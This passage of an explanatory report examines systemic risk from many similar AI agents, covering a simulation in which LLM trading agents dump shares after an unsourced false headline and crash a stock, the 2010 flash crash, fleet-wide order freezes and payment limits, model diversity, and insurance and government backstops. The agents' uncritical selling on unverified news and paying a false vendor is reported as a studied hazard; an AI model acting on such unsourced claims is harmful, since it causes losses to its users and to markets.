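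Nobody knows how strongly agents herd in real markets. Ren and colleagues found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents.

### A false headline

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) estimated how many agents it would take to cause a crash. They first showed three small models an unsourced headline claiming that the SEC was investigating a company. The DeepSeek and Gemini models sold every time and the GPT model sold 77% of the time, nearly always selling all 300 shares they held. They then put hundreds of agents that behaved this way into a simulated market for a stock priced at $100.

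With 100 DeepSeek agents, the headline caused the price to fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs. This happened in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 300. Each agent sold $30,000 of shares that it already owned, well within its limits. But 400 agents together sold up to 120,000 shares in about four minutes, and the price fell by more than 9%. When a single seller spread the sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, the price fell by only 2.6%.

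The simulated stock was thinly traded. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash, which is 1% of the agent trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. Real agents would also be less synchronised. When each agent traded on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still caused one in 97%.

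### The crash of 6 May 2010

Automated sellers had interacted in a similar way in 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives 30 September 2010 as the date of their final account.

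On May 6, 2010, markets were already nervous about Europe's economy and buyers were becoming scarce, CFTC commissioner Chilton recalled in *Crash Cart* (2010). At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth more than $4 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

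That rule treated high volume as a sign of plentiful buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would sell 900 in the next, and if 30,000 did, it would sell 2,700. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, were passing the same contracts back and forth. According to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their own holdings. This raised the volume without adding buyers who would hold the contracts, so the program sold faster.

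Other programs spread the fall from futures to shares by buying the cheap futures and selling shares or funds that tracked the same index. These programs worked as their owners had designed them to, unlike Knight Capital's router. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that long-term investors had sold about 80,000 contracts by 2:45 and bought only 50,000.

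At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. After the pause, buyers returned and futures prices stabilised. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, some to a penny, because automated traders had withdrawn. Most had recovered by 3 p.m.

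The pause came at the day's lowest futures price, which suggests it helped, although we can't tell from one crash what would have happened without it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee concluded the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news. Staff might also need hours to find a false vendor in a shared database.

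### Market halts and limits on a whole fleet

Regulators are now asking whether AI agents could cause something similar. The Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, according to Wang and Saxena. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI agents on brokerage platforms, including the risk that the agents trade alike. A December 2025 report on AI from an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, raised the concern that institutions using similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise, according to Ross and colleagues.

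Existing trading halts may not be enough. American exchanges pause trading in a large company's shares if the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the false headline never triggered this pause in 300 runs. The agents sold over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

A faster control did work. When software outside the models froze every agent's orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall in price, the headline reduced the price by only 1.1%. But the software also produced false alarms, and 400 Gemini agents set off the freeze an average of 2.4 times in a calm hour. Another limitation is that a broker could freeze only its own customers' agents.

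Some limits can make a crash worse. The researchers tested a stop-loss, which sells an agent's shares automatically once it has lost 3%. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past the 3% mark, and in 400 of 450 runs the price fell by more than half. A limit that stopped the losing agents from trading did not have this effect.

Payments have no central exchange that could pause them all, but an agent's provider could limit what its whole fleet pays to any new payee. With a limit of $100,000 a day, the false vendor would receive 20 payments of $4,900 instead of 10,000 such payments. The limit would also delay payments to an honest new supplier that suddenly became popular, and a criminal with 100 accounts under different names could still take $9.8 million a day.

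Banks and card networks see payments from many providers' agents, so they could apply a limit across providers. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a personal article on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton suggests registering agents' wallets, capping their value or volume, and preparing powers to cut agents off in an emergency. Cutting off every agent would stop the fraud but also halt genuine payroll and supplier payments, so firms would need another way to pay.

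### A variety of models

An insurer could spread its 10,000 policies evenly over agents from three providers. If each provider had a separate 1% chance of a fault that hit all its customers, one fault would cost about $333 million instead of $1 billion. Faults would occur in about three years out of 100 instead of one, so the average cost would not change. Spreading the policies would not help if agents from all three providers used the same false vendor list.

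Wang and Saxena's results illustrate this limit. A mixture of the three models still crashed the market in 92% of headline runs with 200 agents. Mixing models helped more when the selling began elsewhere. In a crash like the one in 2010, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%, while a mixture of models deepened it to 12.8%.

Using different models also has a drawback for each firm. If Acme chose a less common model that got 0.6% of payments wrong instead of 0.3%, it would make 12 more mistakes a year, while most of the benefit would go to other firms. Varying when agents act could cost firms less. If the 10,000 agents paid new vendors at random times over a week, the first firms to notice the fraud could warn the rest.

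### Reinsurance, catastrophe bonds and mutual insurance

Insurers currently protect themselves from common-cause losses with exclusions and low policy limits, which leave customers to bear the losses. To offer more cover, insurers would need someone to share the risk.

Reinsurance is insurance that an insurer buys. The insurer with 10,000 policies might pay the first $20 million of each year's claims itself and buy reinsurance for the next $180 million. That $200 million would be ample for independent claims but would leave $800 million unpaid after the shared fault. Reinsurers can cover both hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan because one doesn't cause the other. But a reinsurer's ten AI insurance customers might all depend on the same three models.

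Investors in a catastrophe bond put money in a trust and earn extra interest, but lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster occurs. Because the money is already in the trust, it is available when claims arrive. If investors wanted an extra 6% on a $200 million bond, the insurer would pay them $12 million a year to cover a 1% yearly chance of losing the full $200 million, which is an average loss of $2 million a year. According to Trout and colleagues, these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and investors in AI bonds would know much less about the models than the developers do.

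Trout and colleagues also propose that the leading AI developers jointly own a mutual insurer to cover one another's catastrophes. American nuclear plant owners have one, and members who may have to pay for another's accident have a reason to insist on safe practices. In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze draws a similar model from shipowners' insurance clubs, which date from 1855. Shipping has many owners to share a loss, but if one of three dominant AI developers failed, the other two would have to bear most of the cost, and their models might have the same flaw.

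### The $100 billion scenario and government backstops

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years. They assume the $100 billion for their scenario rather than calculating it from a model of losses. They draw on studies of cyber catastrophes and on the attacks of 11 September 2001 to argue that the wider cost could be much larger. By their figures, those attacks destroyed lives and property worth about $56 billion in today's money, but the total economic loss was about $150 billion. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover afterwards, which halted construction projects whose loans required it.

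AIUC, which led the work, has a commercial interest in such warnings because its chief executive has predicted a $500 billion market for insuring agents, according to Fortune (2025). Insurance Business describes the $100 billion as a risk scenario, not a forecast. Agents with limits like Acme's could cause that much damage through payments only if 4 million firms each lost a full monthly allowance of $25,000. Trout and colleagues also consider much wider disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure.

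Private insurers can probably cope with losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, while governments would probably cover most of anything larger. The Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of American nuclear accidents in this way. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. Under the same scheme, insurers and AI companies could cover a $1 billion loss from a fault shared by many agents without public money, but a $100 billion loss would leave the government with about $86.5 billion.

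The United States took another approach to terrorism insurance after 2001. According to AI Frontiers, insurers must offer cover and pay a deductible based on their premiums, and the government shares extreme losses above a threshold. Trout and colleagues call this a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard, whereas Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net income.

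A government that agreed to cover AI losses could ask for something in return, such as premiums from developers or a limit on total payments to new payees. It would have to set those terms in advance, because after a disaster it could hardly refuse to help thousands of ruined firms.
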